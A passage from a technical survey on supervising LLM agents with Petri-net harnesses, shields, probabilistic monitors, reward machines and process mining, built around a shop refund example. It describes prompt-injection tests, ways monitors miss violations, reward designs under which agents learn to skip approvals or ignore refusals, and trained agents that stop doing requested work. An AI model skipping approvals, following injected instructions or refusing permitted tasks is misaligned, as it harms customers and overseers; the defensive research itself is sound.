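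| Refund when the agent cancels | Monitor of the next step | Shield | Nonblocking supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Pending | permits | refuses | refuses |
| Not requested | permits | permits | refuses |
| Paid | permits | permits | permits |

The monitor needs only the rule, but the shield and the supervisor also need information about which events can follow which others, and which of those events cannot be blocked.

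### An execution harness built on a Petri net

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply Ramadge and Wonham's theory to language-model agents. They represent the state of a case as a Petri net in which marks stand for approvals, budgets and other facts. Tool calls are controllable, and tool results, human decisions and outside incidents are not. A proposed call runs only if it passes four checks:

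1. An interface finds a matching action in the net.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments.
3. The net holds the marks that the action needs.
4. The supervisor permits the action in the current state.

For every condition, the designer decides whether an action uses up the mark or only tests for it. If issue_refund only tested for an approval, one approval would allow any number of refunds. If it uses up the mark, the accidental retry of the coffee-machine refund fails the third check. A mark can also carry data, such as an order number and an amount, so that an approval for one order can't be used for another. Text in the chat creates no marks, so a customer's claim that the manager has already agreed doesn't count as an approval.

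The harness does not detect malicious arguments unless the validator or another step in the process checks them. Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator, and they exclude cases in which an attacker tricks a human into approving something harmful.

The main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and starts a rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and no release may go live during a freeze. In the first version of the process, a rollout completes by itself once it has started. If an incident arrived just before completion, the release could go live during the freeze, because no program can block either event. The backward calculation therefore removes every state with a rollout under way, so no safe supervisor lets the agent deploy anything.

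Splitting the rollout into two phases fixes this. The software first reaches a staging area and goes live only when the agent calls a separate publish action, which the supervisor can refuse during a freeze and permit afterwards. This net can reach 32 states, of which 30 are safe and can lead to a proper end, and these include successful deployments. A single cancel_and_refund tool would cause the same problem for the shop. A shield would always refuse it because it would take a case straight from A to F. With separate tools for cancelling and refunding, the agent can take the steps in a safe order.

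The first version also shows why it matters which events the designer marks as uncontrollable. In one calculation, Gu and Zhu treated the reviewer's decision as controllable. To prevent approvals that the agent could never use, the resulting supervisor disabled the human's approval, which no program can do in practice. Once they reclassified the tests' verdicts and the reviewer's decision as uncontrollable, the calculation showed that no safe and nonblocking supervisor existed.

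### From the net to the real system

The safety proof applies to the net. Gu and Zhu prove that it carries over to the running system under four assumptions, and they show that dropping any one of them can lead to an unsafe state:

| Assumption | How a failure causes harm |
|---|---|
| The net's initial state matches reality | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Every step changes the net and the system in matching ways | The interface mistakes deletion of the live database for deletion of a test copy |
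| Every state that the net treats as safe really is safe | The designer forgot to forbid states in which a password has leaked |
| No action or outside event bypasses the harness | The agent deploys from a command line, or nobody reports an incident |

A sandbox can stop actions from bypassing the harness, but it cannot ensure that outside events reach the harness. In the coffee-machine case, the harness must receive the provider's answer before it checks the next call. If the provider declines and the message gets lost, the net stays in B, which is harmless here because the supervisor keeps refusing the cancellation. A missed freeze, however, is dangerous because the harness still permits the release. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source of a freeze before it admits a release. If an event does not fit the current state, the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a human.

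They tested the harness against injected instructions, using a simple script in place of a language model. The script proposed the right next step most of the time, jumped two steps ahead with a probability of 15%, and sometimes followed an injected instruction to deploy immediately. They compared the harness with a simulated classifier that missed 10% or 30% of the injected requests. Even without injections, about 15% of runs with the classifier ended in an unapproved deployment, because the classifier did not stop the script's own premature requests. The harness allowed no unapproved deployments, because its net cannot deploy without an approval mark. It refused about 1.5 proposals per run that did not come from an injection, but the script still completed every task because it carried on after each refusal. A language model might repeat the refused call or give up.

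### Why the most permissive supervisor can refuse more often

For a given net, one safe and nonblocking supervisor permits every call that any other such supervisor would permit. Engineers call it maximally permissive and usually prefer it because it seems to interfere least. In the classical theory, an event that the supervisor disables doesn't happen. But a language model whose call is refused receives an error message and may try again, and each attempt requires another run of the model. Gu and Zhu show that, when retries are counted, the most permissive supervisor can cause arbitrarily more refusals than a stricter one.

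Suppose the shop's agent can settle a case directly or first open an attachment from the customer. The attachment contains hidden instructions to refund 3,400 euros to a stranger, but opening it breaks no rule. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent open it and then blocks the forbidden refund each time the agent proposes it. A stricter supervisor stops the agent from opening the attachment.

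Let a be the probability that the agent proposes opening the attachment rather than settling the case, and b the probability that, having read it, the agent proposes the forbidden refund rather than settling the case. The agent draws again with the same probabilities after each refusal. The expected numbers of refusals are:

`most permissive: a × b / (1 − b)`

`stricter: a / (1 − a)`

If a is 0.5, the stricter supervisor causes one refusal on average, whatever the value of b. The most permissive supervisor causes 0.5 refusals if b is also 0.5, 4.5 if b is 0.9, and 49.5 if b is 0.99. This number grows without limit as b approaches 1.

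A cap on model calls limits the cost, but tasks fail when the agent runs out of calls. With 20 calls per case, a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, this happens in about 41% of cases under the most permissive supervisor and in about one case in a million under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu also describe how to compute the supervisor that minimises the expected cost. It refuses every call that the most permissive supervisor refuses, plus any call that would cost more on average to let through than to make the agent try again. In the release example, the tests and the security scan can run in either order. The supervisor makes the scan run first if the probability that the agent will demand an early deployment after the tests exceeds 43/60, or about 72%. When that probability is 90%, running the scan first reduces the extra refusals from about 4.4 to 1.2 per run.

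The calculation requires an estimate of what the agent will propose. A wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the method only removes permissions from a supervisor that is already safe, but it can increase the number of calls the agent needs. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong estimate results in the agent needing 100 calls on average instead of 2.

The assumption of constant probabilities may not hold for real agents, since a model often changes its next proposal after reading an explanation. The analysis also assumes that the agent doesn't know which calls the supervisor would permit. Showing it the list, as a masking shield does, could avoid many refusals. But a hijacked model could still propose a call that isn't on the list, and an attacker would learn at once which calls are permitted, instead of working it out one refusal at a time.

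### Estimating risk from past runs

A non-probabilistic shield treats rare outcomes the same as common ones. Probabilistic methods estimate how likely a violation is and intervene only when the risk is too high. Könighofer and colleagues calculate, for each action, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could achieve after taking it. Their shield blocks an action if this risk is too far above that of the safest available action, so at least one action is always allowed. The method needs probabilities for the environment's behaviour but makes no assumption about what the agent will choose.

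ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, predicts the agent's choices as well. Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a monitor that learns from recorded runs:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. A program counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. If 31 of 184 moves out of a state switch the stove on, the probability is about 17%. A small addition to each count keeps a possible move from having probability zero just because it was missing from the records.
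3. A model checker calculates the probability that a run will stay safe from each state onwards.
4. During a run, ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

The result of the second step is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

For the coffee-machine order, suppose that in past runs the agent cancelled early in 30% of cases and the provider declined 10% of refunds. Another monitor already blocks cancellations after a decline. In state B, the chance of a violation is 30% of 10%, or 3%, so the case is 97% likely to stay safe. After an early cancellation, in state F, it is only 90% likely to stay safe. With a threshold of 95%, ProbGuard would warn the agent in F, after the cancellation. With a threshold of 98%, it would warn the agent in every case that reached B, including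 the 70% in which the agent would have waited anyway.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used the model gpt-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
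| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent lowered the unsafe rate by 38 percentage points and the completion rate by 49. Warnings gave a better trade-off, lowering the unsafe rate by 27 points and the completion rate by 12. But they offer no guarantee, because the model can ignore them.

A second test used Apollo, a self-driving system with no language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, which also produced false alarms in every safe run. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with three of the seven under one second.

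The estimates also rest on little data. According to the paper's analysis, keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, even a weaker guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per scenario and say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the model.

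ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and does not update the chain afterwards, so its probabilities describe one model with one prompt, however many runs it collects. Suppose the shop adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to cancel orders quickly, before the warehouse ships them, and early cancellations rise from 30% to 90% of cases. The true risk in state B triples to 9%, which should trigger a warning at the 95% threshold. The stored chain still gives 3%, so ProbGuard gives no warning. A new model or a customer who hides instructions in an email could have the same effect. The shield for the order rule would block early cancellations in all these cases, because its calculation does not depend on how often the agent proposes them.

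The chain can be wrong even if nothing changes. It assumes that the future depends only on the facts the expert chose. If the agent cancels early mainly when a customer has threatened to complain, a chain without that fact averages over calm and angry customers, overstating the risk for the calm ones and understating it for the angry ones. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical bounds do not cover this kind of error.

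## Reward machines as a training signal

Monitors and shields restrict an agent's actions without changing what it tries to do. Reinforcement learning can change what the agent tries to do, because it makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward machine is a state machine that calculates the reward from the order of events.

### States, labels and payments

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refine a definition that they first proposed in 2018. In its simple form, a reward machine has five parts:

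`⟨U, u₀, F, δu, δr⟩`

U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the start, and F contains the terminal states, in which the task ends. The other two parts are functions:

`δu: U × 2^P → U ∪ F`

`δr: U × 2^P → ℝ`

P is a set of event names. Several events can occur in one step, so each step is labeled with a subset of P, and 2^P is the set of all such subsets. Given the current state and the latest events, δu returns the next state and δr returns the reward.

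The machine gets its events from a labelling function. This function takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation afterwards, and returns the names of the events that apply. In the refund process, it might return "approved" when an employee's decision appears in the approval system.

For refunds above 200 euros, a reward machine could look like this:

| Current state | What happened | Next state | Reward |
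|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | approved | Approved | 0 |
| No approval | refused | Closed | 0 |
| No approval | issue_refund | Refunded | −4 |
| Approved | issue_refund | Refunded | 0 |
| Refunded | issue_refund | Refunded | −4 |
| Refunded | notify | Closed | 10 |

All other events leave the state unchanged and give no reward. The proper coffee-machine refund earns 10, and the accidental retry reduces the total to 6. A shield would block the retry, but with a reward machine the agent can still make every call in the table, both during training and afterwards.

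### Why the agent needs the machine's state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current situation, the action and the resulting situation. The refund reward isn't Markovian, because it also depends on whether an approval came earlier.

If the agent sees only the order and the customer's record, the same call to issue_refund brings a penalty of 4 in some cases and none in others, and the agent cannot tell these cases apart. It learns an average value for the call and cannot learn to wait for approval. Adding the machine's current state to what the agent sees separates the two cases, because the call always brings a penalty of 4 in "No approval" and none in "Approved".

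Toro Icarte and colleagues show that adding the machine's state to the task makes it an ordinary Markovian problem, and that every policy earns the same expected reward in the original and modified tasks. Standard algorithms therefore work on the modified task, and those guaranteed to find the best policy keep that guarantee. Pairing the situation with the machine's state gives the same kind of product that a model checker searches.

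A language model agent usually has the history already, because it reads the conversation so far, including any approval. The reward machine therefore mainly calculates the reward.

The machine can also speed up learning. After each real step, a program can work out the reward the step would have received from every other machine state, and train the agent on all these results. In the refund process, the agent could learn from a single call to issue_refund that the call brings a penalty of 4 without an approval and no penalty with one. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. The robot averaged nine laps per attempt by the end of training, while the same learning algorithm without the extra results was no better than random after 30 million steps.

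### Small worlds and learned machines

Much of the literature on reward machines uses small simulated worlds. Besides the robot, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested reward machines on an office grid, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, and a box of bouncing coloured balls. In the office, the agent has to deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. The first case study in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) still uses grids, of 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 squares, where an agent picks up a key and opens a door. These tests show that the machines help agents learn tasks with several ordered steps, but they offer little evidence about how agents would handle customers who argue or tools that fail.

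In these worlds the designer usually writes the machine, but a program can also learn one from an agent's experience. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use constraint solving to find the smallest machine that explains the rewards an agent received while exploring. Unlike earlier algorithms, theirs allows random noise in the rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also addresses noise.

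A machine learned this way reconstructs an existing reward. If the shop's reward gave full credit for unapproved refunds, the learned machine would too. Other work starts from a description of the task. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large general-purpose models to write the machines, and *RM-VLM* (2026) derives machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects them to images. The resulting machines have finitely many states, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to machines with a stack.

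### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose employees approve half of all requests. An agent that always asks earns 10 in half its cases and nothing in the others, which averages 5. An agent that never asks loses 4 to the penalty and then earns 10 every time, which leaves 6. Training for the highest reward therefore teaches the agent to skip the approval, even though the machine detects and penalises every violation.

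If employees approve a fraction q of requests and the penalty is p, asking is worth 10q and skipping is worth 10 − p. Asking pays better only if:

`p > 10 × (1 − q)`

The penalty must exceed 5 when employees approve half of the refunds and 9 when they approve one in ten, so the refunds they refuse most often need the largest penalty.

The table also closes the case after a refusal. If the case stayed open, an agent could ask first and then refund the money even if refused. It would earn 10 in half its cases and 6 in the other half, or 8 on average. An agent that accepts the refusal earns nothing, so only a penalty above 10 would remove the incentive to ignore it.

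A better remedy is to reward the right result instead of the refund. If a case that ends properly after a refusal also earns a reward of 10, asking is worth 10 and skipping is still worth 6.

### Larger penalties

A penalty of 100 would also discourage skipping, but it applies to accidents too. Suppose an agent always asks but still issues a double refund by mistake in 6% of cases. Asking is worth 5 − 0.66 = 4.34 with a penalty of 11, but 5 − 6 = −1 with a penalty of 100, so under the larger penalty the agent does better by never handling refunds.

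Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the "inaction trap". They trained language models by comparing several attempts at the same task and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, a reward based only on the outcome gives the model nothing to learn from, but a penalty for each forbidden action still separates the attempts that broke a rule from those that didn't.

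In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run. The rules included checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Adding penalties for breaking rules reduced violations to near zero, and task success stayed high. When the researchers kept the penalties but removed the outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every training run.

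Another experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on TerminalBench, where an agent works in a real command shell. Penalties reduced destructive commands and other violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The model's productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per run, so it did not become passive. But it completed only 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% when trained on the outcome alone. With success this low, the test provides little evidence about whether penalties would harm a capable agent.

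Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress. If the shop penalised its agent for every step that brought a refund no closer, the agent could minimise its penalties by taking no steps. Their full method also gives a small reward for the compliant action, such as obtaining an approval, and starts with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour. Without the examples, a model may never try the compliant route, so no reward can reinforce it.

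### Removing the shield after training

Another option is to train the agent behind a shield and remove the shield once the agent has learned. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake, in which an agent loses if it crashes. Each trained agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
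|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

When all the agents ran without the shield, the one that had trained without it was the safest. The others had seldom or never experienced a crash, so they had learned less about avoiding one. Penalising them for blocked moves narrowed the gap but did not close it, possibly because the shield also blocked and penalised moves that might lead to a crash only several steps later, and that connection is harder to learn.

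Alshiekh and colleagues also point out that punishing the agent for each action the shield replaces does not guarantee that the agent's final policy avoids those actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing out the shield instead. The shield acts with a probability that falls over time, so the agent makes some unsafe choices and receives the negative rewards for them. A shop could do this with simulated customers, but with real customers the agent would pay out real money while it learned.

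### AgentLTL: rules as a score

A reward can also come directly from rules in temporal logic. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language that adds variables to the usual temporal operators, so a rule can cover every order number, file or customer in a trace. For the shop, a rule could require that every refund follow an approval of the same order. The checker substitutes each order number from the trace into the rule and tests each result. Developers can also add their own yes-or-no tests, and the same rules can block calls while an agent works.

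Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the weighted fraction of rules that the trace satisfies:

`C = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)`

Suppose the shop gives its identification, approval and notification rules weights of 3, 4 and 3. A trace that breaks only the approval rule scores 0.6. Partial scores help training because an agent that gets most steps right receives a higher reward than one that gets none right. But a trace with an unapproved refund can then score more than half of the maximum.

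Elkoussy and Perez used this score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Compliance made up half of the reward, the final answer a quarter, and how closely the tool calls matched a reference run the remaining quarter. These weights allow the same trade-off as the refund machine. Leaving aside the match with the reference run, a correct answer with a compliance score of 0.6 earns 0.55, while a wrong answer in the right format with perfect compliance earns 0.525.

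The training set had 300 examples, built from 15 simple patterns of sequences, branches and repeated steps, each with three to seven tool calls. The model made 16 attempts at each example. The researchers then tested it on new tasks:

| Test | Correct answers, before and after | Compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |
| Benchmark tasks unlike any training pattern | 13.3% → 46.7% | 0.606 → 0.724 |
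| Two patterns left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |

The gains on unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures. Its average number of tool calls per benchmark task also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. However, it never solved the tasks that combined nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the score gives no useful signal to a model that can't produce even part of a correct run.

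These results do not isolate the effect of the rules, because the reward also depended on correct answers and on matching the reference run. The tools were also synthetic, with names such as tool_a, and performed fixed operations on whole numbers, so the runs included no tool failures or customer objections. The compliance score of 0.775 is an average over weighted rules, not the share of runs without a violation, so the trained model still broke rules carrying 22.5% of the weight on average.

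### Learning from a gate's refusals

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a monitor that already blocks an agent's forbidden tool calls to train that agent. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task several times with the monitor switched off. The monitor then replayed the recorded runs and marked every call it would have blocked. Yu paired successful runs that had no violation with runs that had one, and cut off the violating runs just after the forbidden call. Training made the compliant runs more likely relative to the violating ones. The method doesn't require choosing a penalty size for violations, because it uses only which run in each pair is better.

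The tests came from AgentDojo, the benchmark with hidden attacker instructions. On tasks held out from training, with the monitor still off, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. In a control experiment, the rejected runs used for training were failures without any violation. The resulting agent still broke rules in 31.9% of runs, so the improvement came mainly from the monitor's verdicts.

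The agent improved partly by avoiding certain actions. In the travel tasks, it stopped creating calendar entries, including ones the user had asked for, and its success rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. In a separate test on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, a model trained in a similar way stopped changing bookings. It made no changes in 60 simulated conversations but still passed 31.7% of them, compared with 40.0% before this stage of training. A shop that tracked only violations and overall success could miss that its agent had stopped issuing refunds.

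The agent also learns the monitor's mistakes. Of 71 successful training runs that the monitor marked as violations, 26 contained a change that the user had requested and the monitor wrongly refused. Yu recommends finding such errors before training by replaying ordinary runs through the monitor.

Yu argues for keeping the monitor after training. With it switched on, it intervened in 8.8% of the trained agent's runs, down from 39.2%.

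## Comparing logs with process models after the fact

Yu trained an agent by replaying its finished runs through a monitor. Companies study finished cases of human work in a similar way, by analysing event logs from business software. This field is called process mining. Two of its tasks are relevant here. Discovery produces a process model that describes a log, and conformance checking finds where a log differs from an existing model.

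A conformance checker works on closed cases, so it cannot stop a refund as a live monitor can, but it can check thousands of complete traces together. Both examine the agent's steps instead of its answers. This matters because, as Elkoussy and Perez point out, an agent that skips its look-ups can still give the same correct answer as one that makes them.

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) reports that few organisations use conformance checking in practice. The reasons include the heavy computation that many techniques need and the lack of a process model to check against. The paper describes three main techniques: rule checking, token replay and alignments.

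We can compare the three using a simplified model for refunds above 200 euros, which has six steps in a fixed order: identify, get order, check, approve, refund, notify. The log of the coffee-machine case contains only identify, get order, refund and notify. The agent paid out 340 euros without checking eligibility or getting approval.

### Broken rules and missing marks

Rule checking derives rules from the model, similar to the Declare rules, and counts how many a trace breaks. Fitness, the degree to which a trace agrees with the model, is the share of rules that the trace satisfies. It depends on which rules the program derives. If the rules require each of the six steps to occur, the trace breaks two of the six rules, and its fitness is 0.67. If the rules allow each step only after the step before it in the model, the trace breaks one of the five rules, and its fitness is 0.8.

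Token replay runs the trace through a Petri net, moving the marks, or tokens, as it goes. When a step lacks a mark that it needs, the program inserts one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the end, it counts the unused marks as remaining. With m missing, r remaining, c consumed and p produced marks, the fitness is:

`½ × (1 − m/c) + ½ × (1 − r/p)`

In the coffee-machine case, the refund requires a mark that only the approval can produce, so the program inserts one. The mark for the eligibility check is left unused. Including the marks that open and close the case, the replay consumes five marks and produces five. The inserted mark counts as missing and the unused one as remaining, so the fitness is 0.8.

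Suppose the agent instead runs the check and obtains the approval after it has notified the customer. The waiting mark lets the check go through, and the check produces the mark required for the approval. The replay still has one missing and one remaining mark, but now out of seven, so the fitness rises to 0.86 even though the check and approval came after the money had left.

The problem gets worse when a case differs greatly from the model, because the program then inserts many marks. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) calls this token flooding. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes that a place can then hold several marks even if the original net never allows more than one. The extra marks can allow later steps that the model forbids.

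### Aligning a trace with the model

An alignment avoids this by finding the permitted run that is closest to the trace. It pairs the two step by step, using three kinds of move:

- Synchronous move: the trace and the model take the same step.
- Model move: the model requires a step that the trace lacks.
- Log move: the trace contains a step that the model does not permit at that point.

The coffee-machine case has this alignment, with a dash where the trace lacks a step:

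| Log | Model | Move |
|---|---|---|
| identify | identify | synchronous |
| get order | get order | synchronous |
| – | check | model |
| – | approve | model |
| refund | refund | synchronous |
| notify | notify | synchronous |

If synchronous moves are free and every other move costs 1, this alignment costs 2. In the worst case, nothing would match, and the program would need a log move for each of the four recorded steps and a model move for each of the six required ones. Fitness compares the two costs:

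`1 − 2 / (4 + 6) = 0.8`

When the check and the approval come too late, the best alignment has a cost of 4 out of a possible 12, so the fitness falls to 0.67. Unlike token replay, the alignment gives no credit for these late steps.

Finding an optimal alignment can be slow. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for safe and sound workflow nets, so a well-formed model does not guarantee a fast check. For process trees, which build a model from nested blocks of sequences, choices, loops and parallel work, the problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly verify a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly.

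The difficulty comes mainly from parallel work. If the number of marks in the net never exceeds a fixed limit, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the trace. The program can then search a graph that pairs each position in the trace with each state of the model, and take the shortest path to the end. The refund process meets this condition, because a plain state machine corresponds to a net with a single mark, and even the net with the returned parcel never holds more than two.

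### Why fitness does not measure harm

In another example trace, the agent completes all six steps in order but repeats the "get order" and "check" steps, which does no harm. In a further one, it completes all six steps but issues the refund twice because the payment system was slow.

| Trace | Cost of deviations | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| No check, no approval | 2 | 1 − 2/(4 + 6) = 0.80 |
| Two harmless repeats | 2 | 1 − 2/(8 + 6) ≈ 0.86 |
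| Double refund | 1 | 1 − 1/(7 + 6) ≈ 0.92 |

The unapproved refund and the harmless repeats receive the same penalty for deviating from the model, and their scores differ only because one trace is longer. The double refund, which costs the shop 340 euros, gets the highest score of the three. Fitness measures how much of a trace matches the model, so it cannot rank deviations by harm.

Schwanen and van der Aalst point out that different deviations can have different weights. If the shop gives a missing approval a weight of 10 and every other deviation a weight of 1, the first trace drops to 0.42 and the harmless repeats rise to 0.91. But weights help only with the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated. The double refund also rises, to 0.95, because the shop has not given an extra refund a higher weight.

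Averaging fitness over many cases hides a violation even more. If 999 cases follow the model exactly and one contains the unapproved refund, the average fitness is 0.9998. Token replay usually adds up the marks of all cases before calculating the score, so adding a faulty case can even raise the fitness. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) gives an example in which adding a second faulty trace to a log raises its fitness from 0.833 to 0.846, because the second trace is longer and most of it fits. For a rule that must never be broken, the shop should therefore count violations and read the alignments of the cases concerned.

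### Models that permit everything

A model can also score well because it permits too much. For example, a model that permits the six refund steps in any order, any number of times, gives every possible log of those steps a fitness of 1, including a log full of unapproved refunds. Specialists call this a flower model because its diagram has a central place with the activities looping around it like petals.

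Precision detects such models by measuring how much of the behaviour a model permits appears in the log. One common method compares the steps the model permits next at each point in a trace with the steps that at least one case took there. If every case follows the six steps in order, the fixed sequence has a precision of 1. The flower model permits six steps at each point where the cases take only one, so its precision is about 0.17.

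*Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) measures precision only on the parts of the log that the model can replay, and therefore interprets it together with fitness. Low precision is not always a fault. If no employee refused a refund this month, the refusal branch lowers the model's precision, but the shop still needs that branch.

### State machines built from agent traces

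Discovery programs have trouble with agents because agents vary their steps so much. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) ran standard discovery programs on logs of agents that wrote code, browsed the web or served customers. On the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the Inductive Miner produced a model close to a flower model, with a fitness of 1.00 and a precision of 0.14.

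Their own method builds a state machine in three steps:

1. It puts all traces into a tree, in which traces share a branch for as long as their steps agree.
2. It merges all points in the tree that follow the same activity. Every point just after issue_refund, for instance, becomes one state.
3. It deletes any transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless the state has no other way out.

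Each machine has one state per activity plus a start state. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and took a fraction of a second to build. They could replay, on average, at least 99.7% of the steps in traces that weren't used to build them. They rejected every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9% of real traces whose steps had been shuffled.

Skipped steps, the most relevant test for a business worried about missing approvals, were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted a single step from a trace, the machines still accepted about 20% of the altered traces in the retail tasks, 23% in airline and 39% in telecom.

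The weakness arises because merging leaves the machine with no memory beyond the last step. Suppose every case in the shop's log obeys the rules, with small refunds going straight from the eligibility check to payment and large ones going through approval first. The mined machine still permits an unapproved refund of 340 euros, because issue_refund often follows check_eligibility in the log. The shop could prevent this by recording large refunds under a separate name, but not if some agents reread the order between approval and payment. The machine would then permit a large refund after any get_order.

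The machines are more useful for prediction. Cho and colleagues gave a language model the steps that had most often followed the current one and asked it to predict the next. It predicted better with these steps than with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that supplies typical sequences from successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points across all eight datasets in this comparison.

They also tried to predict which runs would fail. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Fitness alone scored about 0.5. In the τ²-Bench tasks, successful and failed runs used the same transitions and differed only in how often they used them. A classifier scored 0.94 on the telecom tasks, 0.86 on airline and 0.78 on retail when it used details such as the error rate in each state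 and how unusual each step was.

Stopping bad runs early proved difficult. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, a simple monitor flagged runs that kept returning to the same few states. On average, it raised its alarm 32% of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 score (a combination of those two rates) of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of all runs failed. In the retail tasks, only 31% of the alarms were correct, so stopping every flagged run would mostly have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

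A mined process model may still fit an agent's behaviour after its language model changes. A single state machine built from four language models' runs on τ²-Bench could replay all of those runs, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. Building the machine from one model's runs and replaying another's is a stricter test, because the replayed runs were not used to build it. Average fitness in that test was still high, at 0.96 to 0.99. However, *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found that in one coding framework, weak models stopped after a few steps while strong ones explored for more than 40 turns. The two findings are compatible because a machine whose state depends only on the last step does not track the length of a run.

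### Compiling traces into workflows

Logs can also be used to build a fixed workflow. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system in which a language model follows written instructions to analyse traces of several runs of the same task. It removes retries and look-ups whose results the agent never used. It then decides which of the remaining steps depend on each other, and produces a workflow that calls a language model only for decisions the traces do not determine.

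The system makes one call wait for another only if the first needs a value that could only have come from the second, such as an access code. It does not treat order as evidence of dependence. El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of this rule on travel-booking dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies. The assumption that each call depends on the previous one was right 58% of the time. The rule, which also reads the calls' arguments, was right 93% of the time and found 94% of the dependencies.

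In one case study, three runs of an agent requesting money through the payment app Venmo used 34 calls, while the compiled workflow needed 11. To test the workflow on new cases, the researchers withheld each run in turn and let the workflow find the recipient only in ways used in the other two runs. Handwritten rules replaced the one decision left to a language model. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks on the app's final state, including all seven for two of the withheld runs. In the third, the recipient appeared only in the phone's contacts, which the agent had not searched in the other two runs, so the workflow requested no money and escalated the case.

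In a second case study, about songs on a playlist, the system produced no workflow because the records did not show whether the agent had added or removed the songs, and a wrong guess would have altered somebody's music library.

The same rule has a gap when applied to refunds. An approval does not have to produce any value that issue_refund uses, so the data flow does not show that the approval must come first. The system has a label for steps that a policy requires, but the policy has to come from a source other than the data flow. The shop could close the gap by having each approval produce a reference number that issue_refund requires.

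### Past behaviour is not permission

A record of what people did does not show what they were allowed to do, so a model mined from a year of refunds cannot by itself define the permitted process. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) comes close to using a mined model this way. Its software derives specifications for agents, including "normative constraints", from the records of programming projects.

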